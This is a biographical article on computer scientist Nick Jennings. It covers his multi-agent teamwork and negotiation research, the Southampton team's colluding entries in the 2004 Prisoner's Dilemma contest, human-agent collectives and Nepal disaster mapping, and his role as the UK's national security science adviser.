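# Nick Jennings: agent researcher, national security adviser and vice-chancellor

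## Early career at Queen Mary and the doctoral model of teamwork

Nicholas Robert Jennings (born in London in December 1966) is a British computer scientist. He works on software agents and on the ways in which they cooperate, bargain and share tasks with people. He has also advised the UK government on the science of national security, and he now runs a university. His main posts are:

- **1988–1999:** Queen Mary, University of London (then Queen Mary and Westfield College), as research assistant and doctoral student, then lecturer, reader and, from 1997, professor
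- **1999–2016:** University of Southampton, as professor and, from 2014, the UK's first Regius Professor of Computer Science (the monarch creates Regius chairs)
- **2010–2015:** first Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security to the UK government, alongside the Southampton chair
- **2016–2021:** Imperial College London, as vice-provost for research and enterprise and professor of artificial intelligence
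- **Since October 2021:** Loughborough University, as vice-chancellor, the academic and executive head of the institution

In Jennings's research, an agent is a program that pursues goals by choosing its own actions as its surroundings change. A multi-agent system contains several agents that must cooperate, coordinate or bargain because none has complete information or control. The field was a small area of AI when Jennings entered it in the late 1980s, and part of the case for it came from problems with expert systems, a different kind of program.

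An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge, often as if-then rules, and applies it to a task such as diagnosing a fault. By the end of the 1980s companies were using thousands of them. Jennings's doctoral thesis, *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (1992), listed the problems that arose as these systems grew. Their complexity could rise faster than that of the problem they addressed, their rules came to contradict one another, and developers recoded similar knowledge for each new system. Performance also collapsed at the edge of what the rules covered. Some researchers responded by building an enormous store of common-sense facts, and others by building libraries of reusable knowledge. Jennings instead kept the programs small and let them communicate. This also suited companies that already owned several expert systems, written at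 different times by different people, and did not want to scrap them.

### From Exeter to a professorship

Jennings grew up on the Isle of Portland in Dorset and began studying computer science at the University of Exeter in 1985. He told Archives of IT in a 2020 interview that introductory courses in his second year drew him to AI. In 1988 he moved to Queen Mary to start a doctorate under Abe Mamdani, and he worked part-time as a research assistant on ARCHON, a project under the European research programme ESPRIT II. ARCHON's aim was a general framework that would let industrial control programs cooperate. Two of its partners, the Spanish electricity company Iberdrola and the particle physics laboratory CERN, supplied problems for his research.

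About a year after he started, a lectureship became vacant and, by his own account, the department asked him to apply. He was already a lecturer when he finished his PhD in 1992, and he became a professor in 1997. He told Archives of IT that he could build an international reputation quickly because so few people were working on practical uses of multi-agent systems. In 1999 he won the Computers and Thought Award and left for Southampton.

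### How the first agents failed

The doctoral work began with GRATE (Generic Rules and Agent model Testbed Environment), a kit for building multi-agent systems that came with built-in rules for cooperation. For example, one rule made an agent look for help with a task it could not do itself, and another made it pass on information that another agent could use. Developers then added only the knowledge specific to their application. For CERN, developers used GRATE to connect two expert systems that diagnosed faults in a particle beam, finishing in under a week without extending the built-in rules.

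The main test case came from northern Spain, where Iberdrola controlled a high-voltage network of 120 substations and 300 lines. After a fault, engineers in the control room faced a flood of alarm messages and had to work out what had broken. Jennings divided this job among three agents:

- The *monitoring agent* (the "Control System Interface" in the thesis) reads the messages, signals a fault and keeps watching the network.
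- The *diagnosis agent* ("Alarm Analysis Agent") produces a quick list of suspect components and then checks them slowly and carefully.
- The *blackout agent* ("Blackout Area Identifier") works out which part of the network has lost power. A faulty component should lie inside that area, so the diagnosis agent can use the result to discard suspects.

With GRATE this worked well until something unexpected happened. If the monitoring agent found there was no fault after all, the other two carried on diagnosing it. An agent that switched to a more urgent job might drop another agent's request without notice, leaving that agent waiting for the result.

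Jennings traced these failures to GRATE agents never explicitly forming a team. Each acted alone until it received a message or needed help. He looked for a general account of what team membership commits an agent to, from which the agent could infer when it had to inform the others. Patching the cases one by one, for instance with a rule that sent news of a false alarm to the two agents concerned, would have required the developer of every new application to foresee every such case.

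### Joint intentions and joint responsibility

Jennings's thesis starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's argument that an intention is more than beliefs and desires. It is a commitment that lets an agent settle one question and plan the rest around the answer. But commitments need limits, which the thesis illustrates with a story from the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. A robot going to the kitchen to fetch its owner a beer sees a pan on fire but fetches the beer anyway, and the house burns down.

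For teams, Cohen and Levesque had proposed the joint intention, a commitment that a team holds together, beyond the separate intentions of its members. Its core is what they called a joint persistent goal. Suppose that agents *x* and *y* are to bring about *p* (the table has been moved) for a reason *q* (they need to get at a cupboard). They have *p* as a joint persistent goal if:

1. they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true, meaning that each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on;
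2. they mutually believe that both have *p* as a goal;
3. they go on mutually believing that each has *p* at least as a "weak goal", until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds.

An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing *p*, or if it has privately concluded that *p* is done, impossible or pointless and now has the goal of making this known to the other. Write M for mutual belief, G for a goal, W for a weak goal, ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always". The definition is then:

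M(¬p) ∧ M(Gₓ◇p ∧ Gᵧ◇p) ∧ [M(Wₓp ∧ Wᵧp) *until* M(p) ∨ M(□¬p) ∨ M(¬q)]

The weak goal does the practical work. It allows a member to stop lifting the table, but not to walk away in silence.

Jennings objected that this covers the team's goal but not its plan. A government and a national bank may both want lower inflation, want to act together, and know this of each other, but they still will not act jointly unless they can agree on a common plan. His own model, joint responsibility, therefore adds a second commitment to an agreed plan, with separate conditions for when members are released from it. The plan need not be complete when work starts, but the members must accept that they need one. Every member must also be willing and able to contribute something, because each extra member adds to the work of coordination. Avoiding an action that would spoil the plan counts as a contribution.

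*Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems*, a short 1993 summary of the thesis, lists seven conditions under which a member may drop its commitment. Three come from Cohen and Levesque and concern the goal. Jennings added the other four, which concern the plan.

| Commitment | Condition for dropping it | Example from fault diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The team has met the objective | The diagnosis agent has found the faulty components |
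| Goal | The team can never meet it | Too few alarm messages reach the diagnosis agent |
| Goal | The reason for it has gone | The alarms came from a passing disturbance |
| Plan | The result of a step is already available | Another sequence of actions has produced it |
| Plan | The plan does not lead to the objective | The network has changed so much that the agents' models of it are wrong |
| Plan | A member cannot carry out a step | The monitoring agent has lost its data feed |
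| Plan | A member has not carried out an agreed step | An urgent task kept the blackout agent from its work |

Jennings separated commitment to the goal from commitment to the plan because the joint action ends when commitment to the goal lapses. If only the plan fails, the team can reschedule, try again or look for another way to reach the same goal.

In either case, the member that drops its commitment must tell the others. Jennings and Mamdani set out the procedure in *Using joint responsibility to co-ordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (1999). The agent suspends its own part of the work and checks whether it can repair the problem locally. It then tells the other members that it is no longer committed, explains why, and proposes a remedy if it has one. This duty matters because often only one agent can notice the problem. In the Spanish example, neither the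 diagnosis agent nor the blackout agent can detect on its own that an alarm was false.

The developer now answers a fixed set of questions instead of writing a rule for each special case. GRATE might have needed a rule such as "if the fault is transient, inform these two agents". Under joint responsibility, the developer records that a transient fault removes the reason for the diagnosis, and a general rule about lost reasons determines how the agents respond.

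### Fitting a team task into a schedule

Jennings built the model into a revised framework called GRATE*. The agent that detects the need for teamwork becomes the organiser and invites other agents that could help. It then goes through the plan's steps in chronological order, proposing a start time for each to the agent that will perform it. That agent checks the proposal against its existing commitments. GRATE* treats two commitments as inconsistent only if their times overlap, and it resolves the clash by priority.

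The thesis works through a case in which the blackout agent already has two tasks of its own when the team asks it to identify the blackout area:

| Task | Priority | Original time | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the blackout area (for the team) | 7 | – | 20–35 |
| Check restoration premises | 6 | 19–29 | 36–46 |
| Update the network model | 3 | 38–44 | 47–53 |

The team task overlaps with the check of the restoration premises. The team task has the higher priority (7 against 6), so it takes the slot from 20 to 35 and the check moves to the next slot, from 36 to 46. The check now overlaps with the update of the network model, which has a priority of 3 and so moves to the slot from 47 to 53. Both displaced tasks keep their original length, and the schedule is consistent again.

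Neither of them is part of a joint action, so the blackout agent has nobody to inform. If the team task had ranked lowest, the agent would have looked for a free slot and proposed that time to the organiser instead. If a more important job later delayed an agreed team task, the agent would have broken the plan, and the duty to inform would apply.

### What the experiments measured

Jennings tested the model on the fault-diagnosis job with three kinds of group. *Responsible* agents followed joint responsibility. *Implicit* agents formed no team and planned only their own tasks, but sent each other data they had on record as useful to the recipient. *Selfish* agents formed teams and agreed plans as the responsible ones did, but an agent that found the joint action was doomed stopped work without telling anyone. All three groups ran in GRATE*. The electricity programs were simulated because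 the real ones were large and ran on dedicated machines.

The main measure was wasted effort, defined as the number of processing cycles between the event that makes the joint action pointless and the moment an agent stops working on it. An undisturbed diagnosis took 68 cycles. If an alarm turns out to be false at cycle 10 and the diagnosis agent stops at cycle 15, it has wasted 5 cycles.

Jennings first introduced one type of failure at a time. When the alarm was false, the responsible agents still wasted some effort, because the monitoring agent could only detect this at the end of its 7-cycle check, and the diagnosis agent then had to wait for the message. The implicit group did exactly as well, because its monitoring agent had a record that the other two should be told about changes in the network, including false alarms. The two groups also performed equally well when the network changed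 so much that the diagnosis became worthless.

However, the implicit group did as badly as the selfish one when the diagnosis agent ran short of data or the monitoring agent lost its feed, because implicit agents did not report their own condition. In the first case, the monitoring agent would have kept watching the network forever, so Jennings added a cut-off at 80 cycles. The advantage of joint responsibility over the implicit group in these tests therefore came from failures in which an agent got stuck and had no new data to pass on.

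He then varied the chance of failure from 0 to 100 per cent, spread the failures evenly over the model's conditions and the life of the joint action, and averaged the results of 100 runs. The responsible group wasted the least effort and the selfish group the most. As failures became more likely, waste rose much less steeply in the responsible group than in the other two. In a related test, also averaged over 100 runs, Jennings compared only responsible and implicit groups, giving the agents extra short tasks that made them miss agreed times. The responsible agents were warned of delays and did other work in the meantime, while the implicit ones sat idle waiting for results.

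The price showed up when messages were slow:

| Test | Responsible group | Implicit group |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work, message delay of 1 cycle | cycle 19 | cycle 7 |
| Start of work, message delay of 15 cycles | cycle 131 | cycle 7 |
| Five or more coordination rules per cycle | little difference | little difference |
| Fewer than five rules per cycle | slower | faster |

The figure of 7 for the implicit group is the cycle at which the monitoring agent started, and the other two agents started as soon as its message reached them. The gap is still large. At the longest delay, the responsible team did not start until cycle 131, although the job itself takes only about 68 cycles. Each extra cycle of message delay delayed its start by eight cycles, which is about what one would expect from the GRATE* procedure, because the organiser settles the steps one after another and every question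 and answer takes time to arrive.

Processing power mattered less. Jennings reduced the number of coordination rules that an agent could apply in each cycle from 15, more than any agent needed, to one. The responsible group fell behind only when the limit was below five. He had expected a much larger effect and called the result somewhat surprising.

The selfish group loses almost by definition, since it differs from the responsible group only in withholding the message that would let the others stop. The comparison with the implicit group is more informative, but the size of the difference depends on how often agents fail in ways that produce no data. Jennings set that frequency himself by drawing failures evenly from the model's own list, so failures outside the list could not occur. The main measure also leaves out the time spent setting up the team, which is where the responsible group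 does worst.

The tests show that a developer can turn the theory into working software, and that the duty to inform saves effort when things go wrong in a team of three on one simulated job. They cannot show how the model would perform with thirty agents or with lost messages. In 1993 Jennings described the work as an evaluation "on a real-world problem", which is fair because the problem was real, although the programs were stand-ins.

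In his thesis, Jennings believed the results would generalise, but he presented them as underlying trends and warned that the overhead might be prohibitive where joint actions rarely fail. He blamed the slow start on the GRATE* planning procedure, which built every team from scratch, and thought agents could save much of that time by reusing what they knew about one another.

In the last chapter of the thesis, Jennings also identified a gap in the model. An agent in GRATE* can accept a proposed time or suggest another, but it cannot bargain over whether to join the team or what the plan should contain. He called for explicit models of negotiation to fill that gap and began work on them before he left Queen Mary.

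## Research at Southampton: bargaining agents and teams of people and software

In 1999 Jennings moved to the Department of Electronics and Computer Science at Southampton, which had around 100 academics. He told Archives of IT that he had done as much as he could at Queen Mary and wanted to work where the staff had not known him as a PhD student. He joined the Intelligence, Agents and Multimedia group and took it over when its leader, Wendy Hall, became head of department. The group later split into one for web research and another for agents and complex systems.

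Jennings received his Regius chair in 2014, when the Queen created several to celebrate her Diamond Jubilee and Southampton was given one for computer science. The title goes back hundreds of years and usually belongs to older subjects such as theology. Jennings saw it as recognition for his discipline as well as a personal honour.

### How a bargaining agent sets its price

An agent that needs something from another agent with its own interests has to bargain for it. Jennings had begun studying such bargaining before he left London. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) set out a method for agents to make and judge offers. Their example came from BT, where preparing a quotation for a customer's network involved up to six kinds of agent. The customer service agent had to hire an outside agent to check the customer's credit, and the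 two bargained over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract.

Earlier theory showed how to find an ideal bargain if both sides disclosed how they valued each outcome, but competing companies hide this information. Faratin and colleagues therefore looked for rules that would get an agent an acceptable deal, rather than an ideal one, when it knew only its own limits, its deadline and the offers so far.

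Each agent scores a proposed contract between 0 and 1 on every issue and adds up the scores, weighted by importance. It accepts an offer that scores better than the counter-offer it was about to send, and it breaks off the talks if its deadline has passed. An agent may accept an offer it refused earlier, because its own next offer has become more generous.

The simplest way to work out that next offer uses the clock. For a buyer whose acceptable prices run from *min* to *max*:

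offer at time *t* = min + α(*t*)(max − min), where α(*t*) = *k* + (1 − *k*)(*t*/*t*max)^(1/β)

Here *t*max is the deadline, *k* fixes the opening offer and β controls how fast the buyer raises its offer. Suppose a buyer has *k* = 0 and a range of £100 to £200. Halfway to the deadline, β = 0.5 gives α = (½)² = 0.25 and an offer of £125, while β = 2 gives α = √½ ≈ 0.71 and an offer of about £171.

| Time gone | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
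|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| A quarter | £106 | £125 | £150 |
| Half | £125 | £150 | £171 |
| Three quarters | £156 | £175 | £187 |
| All | £200 | £200 | £200 |

Faratin and colleagues call a tactic with β below 1 "Boulware" and one with β above 1 "Conceder". The Conceder buyer risks paying £171 to a seller who would have come down to £130 if the buyer had waited. The Boulware buyer risks getting no deal. If the seller must leave at the halfway point and cannot go below £150, the talks fail because the buyer has offered only £125 by then, although it would have paid up to £200.

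Other tactics depend on scarce resources or on the opponent's behaviour. A buyer with many sellers to choose from can concede slowly, and a buyer that copies the other side's concessions is hard to exploit. An agent can also mix tactics. If a time-based tactic gives £125, an imitative one gives £145 and the agent gives the first three times as much weight, it offers £130. It can change the weights during the talks, for example by moving from Boulware to Conceder when time runs short.

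### Which tactics did best

Faratin and colleagues tested the tactics one at a time in simulated talks between one buyer and one seller about price alone. They matched nine groups of tactics against one another in 200 random settings. The buyer's and seller's price ranges always overlapped, so a deal was always possible.

When deadlines were long, agents that conceded at a roughly steady rate did best on average. The researchers had expected Boulware agents to earn the most, but these agents closed far fewer deals than the others, though they earned a lot from the ones they closed. Short deadlines reduced the number of deals for most tactics and put Conceders ahead of Boulware agents, but steady concession still did best. Boulware agents also sent the most messages. Once the researchers charged for each message, Conceders did better than Boulware agents even with long deadlines.

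The tests also showed an unexpected bias, with buyers earning more than sellers who used the same tactic. This was partly because agents that imitated their opponents' concessions matched them in percentage terms, and a 10 per cent cut in a high price is bigger than a 10 per cent rise in a low one. The rest of the bias came from always letting the buyer make the first offer, which the researchers corrected by choosing at random who went first.

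The ranking of the tactics depends on the opponents. Faratin and colleagues attributed the disappointing Boulware result to the mix of tactics in the test, and a different mix could have produced another winner. They also left out bargaining over several issues at once, which the BT case requires. Loughborough University, Jennings's present employer, says in its profile *Professor Nick Jennings* that negotiation algorithms from his research later controlled engine production lines at DaimlerChrysler and assigned BT's field engineers to repairs. The profile gives no performance figures for either.

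### The 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma contest

In 2004 Jennings and four Southampton colleagues entered a contest in which programs played a game. Unlike bargaining agents, which can exchange offers, these programs could communicate only through their moves.

The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting always scores more, but over many rounds players can reward and punish each other, and cooperating may score better. Tit-for-tat, a program that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, won two well-known computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

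The organisers of a twentieth-anniversary rerun changed the rules. They let researchers enter more than one program, and in one league they added noise, so that moves sometimes went wrong. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explained how the Southampton team took advantage of this. Each team had one leader, which was meant to win, and a number of helpers:

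| | Against the leader | Against a helper | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | cooperates | defects | cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |
| **Helper** | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

Over a game of 200 rounds, a helper could give its leader close to 1,000 points and score almost nothing itself, while an outsider that played the same helper could score little more than 200.

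For this to work, the programs had to recognise one another. Each opened every game with a fixed sequence of moves, one for leaders and another for helpers. Programs from outside the team would often play the sequence by accident if it was too short, but a longer one used up more rounds and was more likely to be disrupted by noise. If one move in ten goes wrong, for example, two programs with three-move openings have a 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, chance of getting all six moves right.

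The team solved this with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data over unreliable lines. The codes add redundant moves that let the receiver repair mistakes. Rogers and colleagues calculated the effect for several codes, including the two that they used in competitions:

| Opening | Moves | Errors it can repair | Team-mates recognise each other | Program tells a stranger from a team-mate |
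|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 3 | 0 | 53% | 75% |
| Hamming code | 7 | 1 | 72% | 88% |
| BCH code | 15 | 3 | 89% | 94% |

In 2004 Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs with the Hamming code. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by the rival entrants Slany and Kienreich, lists Southampton programs in the first three places of the league without noise. They scored between 110,511 and 117,057 points, and the best other program scored 100,611. Southampton also won the noisy league. Rogers and colleagues give a winning margin of 13 per cent over the best competing program.

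### What the win showed

The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), quoted Jennings as saying that the solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* for *Wired*, also reported that the team had beaten tit-for-tat, the previous champion. But the winning leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, so its advantage came from the helpers.

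Slany and Kienreich objected that Southampton had won because of the number of programs it entered. Its 112 programs made up just over half of the 223 entries. The two rivals had also submitted colluding programs, including a leader with more than 10,000 clones, but the organisers admitted only one clone. Each extra clone would have given its leader about 1,000 points and every outsider about 200. They estimated that another hundred clones would have raised their highest-scoring group leader from 96,291 points to 196,291, and Southampton's winner only to 137,057. They had an obvious interest in the answer, but the arithmetic follows from the rules.

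The next year's contest tested the method more fairly, because the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Slany and Kienreich won the league without noise. Southampton, now using the BCH code, won the noisy league by 5 per cent, and the other teams did poorly there. With the number of programs limited, better recognition among Southampton's programs can explain that difference. Recognition was also the new part of Southampton's entry, since Rogers and colleagues credit the French researchers Delahaye and Mathieu with the earlier idea of "master" and "slave" programs.

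Another objection was that the team had won only because the prize went to the highest single score. A blogger at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argued in *Tit for Tat* (2004) that the average Southampton program apparently scored less than tit-for-tat, so a team that wanted the highest total would do better to play tit-for-tat throughout. Some readers replied that many real contests, such as elections, also reward only the winner.

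The simulations that Rogers and colleagues published in 2007 weaken this objection for noisy games. Against 18 other programs, a team of five using the BCH code averaged 2.35 points a round, while the best outsider averaged 2.22. Noise kept disrupting cooperation among the outsiders, but the helpers went on cooperating with one another and so earned back what they gave the leader. When the same field played without the team, tit-for-tat averaged 2.25. Two copies of tit-for-tat in a noisy game also drift towards about 2.25, the average for random play, so five copies would probably have done worse than the team. The blogger's objection still holds for games without noise, because tit-for-tat players then cooperate with each other perfectly well.

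Rogers and colleagues also tried contest formats that other researchers had designed to weed out programs that sacrifice themselves. When each round eliminated the program with the lowest running total, the team of five won every time. When only the latest round counted, it won 55 per cent of the contests.

### From ALADDIN to ORCHID

The participants in this work were all programs or devices, as they were in a project that Jennings joined in 2004 at Briksdalsbreen, a glacier in Norway. Colleagues had placed sensors deep in the ice, and he supplied algorithms that coordinated the sensors to cover as much of the glacier as possible before their batteries ran out. The glacier then eroded much faster than the team had expected, which caused problems for the project.

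ALADDIN (Autonomous Learning Agents for Decentralised Data and Information systems) was the first big project Jennings led. It was a multimillion-pound collaboration with the University of Oxford and the defence company BAE Systems. BAE and the publicly funded Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council shared the cost. The researchers combined machine learning with methods for coordinating agents, and chose disaster response as their main example. Archives of IT lists the project only under "1999 onwards", the period that began with Jennings's move to Southampton. In 2009 the project won an engineering award and a BAE prize for technology transfer.

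Several related projects followed, on supply chains, energy and disasters, and Jennings brought them together in a five-year programme called ORCHID. By his account, potential users of the earlier systems did not want to run them without people involved in the decisions. ORCHID therefore made people part of the system. Its partners included Oxford and the University of Nottingham, where the computer scientist Tom Rodden led the work on the human side. According to *How teams of computers and humans can fight disasters* (2015), an interview with the Oxford researcher Steven Reece, the project had run for about five years by September 2015.

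### Human-agent collectives

Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014) set out the idea behind ORCHID in *Human-Agent Collectives*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*. A human-agent collective is a team of people and software agents in which control passes between them as the task requires. Most earlier systems fixed who led in advance, so either people gave the orders and software assisted, or software handed out small tasks and collected the answers.

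The article illustrates the difference with an imaginary disaster. A person or an agent proposes a plan for the day. Responders may accept it, change a route or insist on a task that the plan left out, and the software replans until they agree. Drones then photograph an area, under orders not to disturb anyone until they have finished. A drone may still ask a person for help if it cannot manoeuvre close to a building, or interrupt if it finds something urgent. As the operation grows to hundreds of people, the coordinators leave more of the planning to the software, but they take it back when the software gets something wrong, such as how tired the responders are.

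Jennings and colleagues used this example to identify four research problems. One is deciding when people should be in control and when software should override them. They argued that agents must show the reasons for their actions, since otherwise people cannot hold anyone to account. A related problem is recording who or what produced each piece of information, and how, so that responders can judge whether to trust it.

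The other two problems are forming teams and motivating them. Existing coordination methods had handled tens of participants, but a large collective might have thousands. Software can also break up and re-form teams whenever the plan changes, while people tend to prefer stable teams that they trust. Jennings could build the duty to inform into his early agents through joint responsibility, but a designer can't program volunteers and has to offer them incentives instead. The effect of incentives is hard to predict. In a US contest to find red balloons, one team won by paying people both for finding balloons and for recruiting others. Essentially the same scheme attracted very few volunteers to a project for heart patients, which appealed mostly to altruism.

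The 2014 article is a research agenda and reports no trial of a complete collective. Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues later built a prototype called HAC-ER, described in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (2016). They tested each part against standard methods that did not use human-agent teams, and evaluated the system as a whole.

### The Nepal earthquake

In spring 2015, earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and then 7.5 struck Nepal. Rescue Global, a British disaster response charity that already worked with ORCHID, asked for help finding the places with the most urgent unmet need. One task was to decide where to send water filters.

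The data came from satellites and volunteers. The company Planet Labs supplied images with a resolution of about 5 metres per pixel, according to Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help researchers classify data. Simmons, Lintott and colleagues (2022) describe the work in *Disaster, Infrastructure and Participatory Knowledge*, a peer-reviewed account of the mapping network behind it. The team planned to compare images from before and after the earthquake and mark the damage, but cloud covered the area for too long. They instead compared recent pre-earthquake images with the existing, incomplete maps of buildings, and predicted which places were likely to need aid.

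The network usually shows each image to at least ten volunteers. Software then estimates how reliable each volunteer is and gives the more reliable ones more weight when it combines their answers. It can do this without a set of correct answers. The resulting map shows where the features of interest are concentrated. ORCHID reported that its Oxford researchers used crowdsourced data to map settlements across the affected areas and marked priority areas for water filters around Kathmandu.

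Jennings told Archives of IT that the charity Rescue Global worked from maps and manual calculations while ORCHID ran its software in parallel. He said the software found some of the same areas more quickly and suggested others that the charity had missed, and when its staff went there they found these were good places for filters. Loughborough University states that the filters brought relief to villagers who would not otherwise have received help in time.

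Neither account gives the number of villages involved, the time the software saved or the number of wrong suggestions it made. It is also unclear whether the charity would have reached the same villages a few days later by its usual method. Simmons and colleagues, who include Reece and two members of Rescue Global, consider it difficult to measure rigorously what such maps add to a disaster response. They also thought it inappropriate to demand data from responders during an emergency, so most of the feedback they receive is qualitative. For Nepal, the published evidence supports the claim that the team produced maps under difficult conditions at the charity's request, but the only sources for the claim that the maps led to help for villages that would otherwise have gone without are Jennings and his university.

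## Posts in government and university leadership

Jennings was the UK government's first Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security from 2010 to 2015, and did much of his ORCHID research during that time. He then moved into university management, first at Imperial College London and later at Loughborough.

### The network of scientific advisers

A Chief Scientific Adviser is a senior scientist who gives independent advice to a government department or on a policy area. According to *"Men of the Professor Type" Revisited* (Riley-Smith, 2012), a study of collaboration between British academics and security officials, these advisers work with ministers and senior officials to make sure that sound evidence informs decisions, although their exact duties vary between departments. They also keep a link to a university, through which the government can reach other researchers. Jennings could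 therefore take the post without giving up his chair.

Security officials particularly needed outside researchers. According to Riley-Smith, the number of scientists and researchers in government defence and security laboratories had fallen from more than 60,000 to fewer than 5,000 in about 40 years.

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser leads the network of advisers and reports to the prime minister and the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant. John Beddington was Chief Scientific Adviser when Jennings started, and Mark Walport took over in April 2013. The Government Office for Science's *Annual Review 2011-12* describes the network's mix of disciplines as a particular strength. At the time, the Treasury's adviser was an economist, the Ministry of Defence's a chemist and the energy department's a physicist, so the government could consult people from several fields on a problem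 that crossed departments. Under Walport the advisers met every week, according to the *GO-Science Annual Report 2013-14*.

### Whom Jennings advised

Sources differ on where Jennings worked in this system. Riley-Smith's 2012 study calls him the Chief Scientific Advisor at the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government body that gave security advice to the operators of essential services such as energy and transport. *Improving the relationship between National Security challenges and academic research* (Riley-Smith, 2013) uses the same title. But IET TV (2014), which carried his talk on protecting the UK in a digital world, placed him at the Government Office for Science, which supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Both descriptions may refer to the same job, since an adviser can be based in one body and serve several.

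Jennings is also missing from the lists of departmental advisers in the 2011-12 review and the Government Office for Science's *GO-Science Annual Review 2012-13*. Both lists include bodies outside the main departments, such as the Health and Safety Executive, so his absence is a little odd. Secrecy may be the reason, since Riley-Smith withheld the names of the intelligence staff he interviewed. But the post was public by February 2014, when a government report named Jennings under his full title. The government's current list, *Chief Scientific Advisers*, includes national security.

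More recent descriptions of the post are clearer. *Professor Danielle George CBE*, the government's page on the present adviser, lists the duties as providing independent scientific advice on national security issues and working with the other advisers on problems that cross departments. A recent job advertisement on Jobs24 adds that the adviser leads on science and technology for the domestic security service MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the communications intelligence agency GCHQ, and reports to GCHQ's director. George started in April 2025, ten years after Jennings left, and the link to CPNI suggests his reporting line may have been different.

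### The science he oversaw

Jennings told Archives of IT that he was "on firm ground" with cybersecurity and analysing large amounts of data, because both were close to his own research. He had to learn about home-made explosives and how to counter them, and about the behavioural science of terrorism, which covers why people commit terrorist acts and what might stop them.

The four fields match priorities that the government published while he was in post. In February 2012 a white paper on security technology set out seven research challenges, which Riley-Smith summarised:

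| Field that Jennings described | Research challenge in the 2012 white paper |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Protect the UK and its assets from cyber threats |
| Data analysis | Extract value from many complex sources of data |
| Home-made explosives | Neutralise improvised explosives and protect people from them |
| Behavioural science | Understand human and social dynamics in security operations |

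The other three challenges were to counter chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, to help organisations communicate quickly, and to identify future risks.

According to Jennings, good science was already going on, but no senior person was leading or coordinating it. He says he set up a "science function" that helped the security community prepare for the longer term. He gave Archives of IT no figures for its staff or budget and no examples of its work. Much of that work was probably classified, so the lack of detail is weak evidence about whether the function succeeded, but it leaves Jennings as the only source for the claim that it helped.

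### Persuading officials

Jennings had worked with companies before, but never inside a government organisation. He found that officials treated science as one consideration among several and cared mainly about what they could use it for. Arguments that would have worked in a university did not necessarily persuade them. He called the security community "very receptive", but said it took him a while to learn "how to be effective and what to be effective about".

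Riley-Smith's interviewees, 39 academics, 11 people from industry and 26 from government, 12 of them from the intelligence agencies, were blunter. The most common complaint, from 39 of the 76, was about trust and communication. Researchers found the agencies secretive and could not get the data they needed to do useful work. One described friendly visitors who came to the laboratory, asked a lot of questions and gave nothing back. Thirty-two interviewees pointed to a clash of cultures. Officials thought academics preferred discovery to building things that worked, and drifted from the agreed plan. Academics thought officials changed jobs too often and, at worst, wanted scientists to approve decisions that politicians had already made. Twenty-eight interviewees complained about money and bureaucracy.

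Jennings may have had an easier time because he was already inside government, while about two-thirds of the interviewees were trying to get in. Still, the two accounts agree on the main point. Riley-Smith concluded that the barriers were mostly cultural, and that officials and academics needed to understand each other's values and incentives to work together well.

In the second half of 2012 Riley-Smith tested several remedies and followed a call for research proposals that the government's Centre for Defence Enterprise ran for MI5 and GCHQ:

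| Remedy | Result by February 2013 |
|---|---|
| Give researchers access to sensitive data | An official provisionally approved the release of a set of unclassified speech recordings |
| Help officials look up current research | Teams in six departments and agencies could use the service, but none did |
| Send officials to meet academics | Three officials met more than 40 academics at 13 institutions and rated the visits highly |
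| Ask for research proposals on behalf of MI5 and GCHQ | More than 30 proposals won funding, but only about 15 per cent of applicants were academic researchers |

The visits worked best, though the test was tiny, with only three officials. They led to a second scheme to introduce officials from CPNI and two other government bodies to researchers who could help detect home-made explosives. That was one of Jennings's fields, and Riley-Smith attached him to CPNI. Riley-Smith thanks him in both reports but does not explain what he did, so the results are better evidence of the problem Jennings faced than of his success in solving it.

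### Reports and programmes from those years

The clearest published record of Jennings's government work is a Blackett review, a short, expert-led government study of a scientific question, often about security. The Home Office and the Ministry of Defence commissioned this one to find better ways of detecting biological hazards. According to the government's summary, *Wide-area biological detection* (2014), the review identified technologies that could help the government detect and respond to an airborne biological attack or a disease outbreak. The Government Office for Science reported that the work was contributing to a government-wide biosecurity strategy.

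The *Blackett Review on wide-area biological detection* lists Jennings alongside university scientists and other advisers, including Chris Whitty from the Department for International Development and Bernard Silverman from the Home Office. Biology was well outside Jennings's research, so the review shows the range the post required. It is a collective report, so his contribution cannot be separated from the rest.

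The same difficulty applies to the wider effort to coordinate security science. According to the Government Office for Science's *Annual Review 2010-11*, the office worked with the Cabinet Office to set up a committee of officials after a defence and security review in October 2010. The committee advised the National Security Council, the group of ministers responsible for security, on the direction of science and technology. Its work sounds close to the coordinating role that Jennings described, but Beddington and then Walport chaired it. The office also helped the Cabinet Office with the cyber security strategy of November 2011 and commissioned a review of gaps in the UK's cyber capabilities. Jennings was well placed to advise on these subjects, but the Government Office for Science credits the work to the office as a whole.

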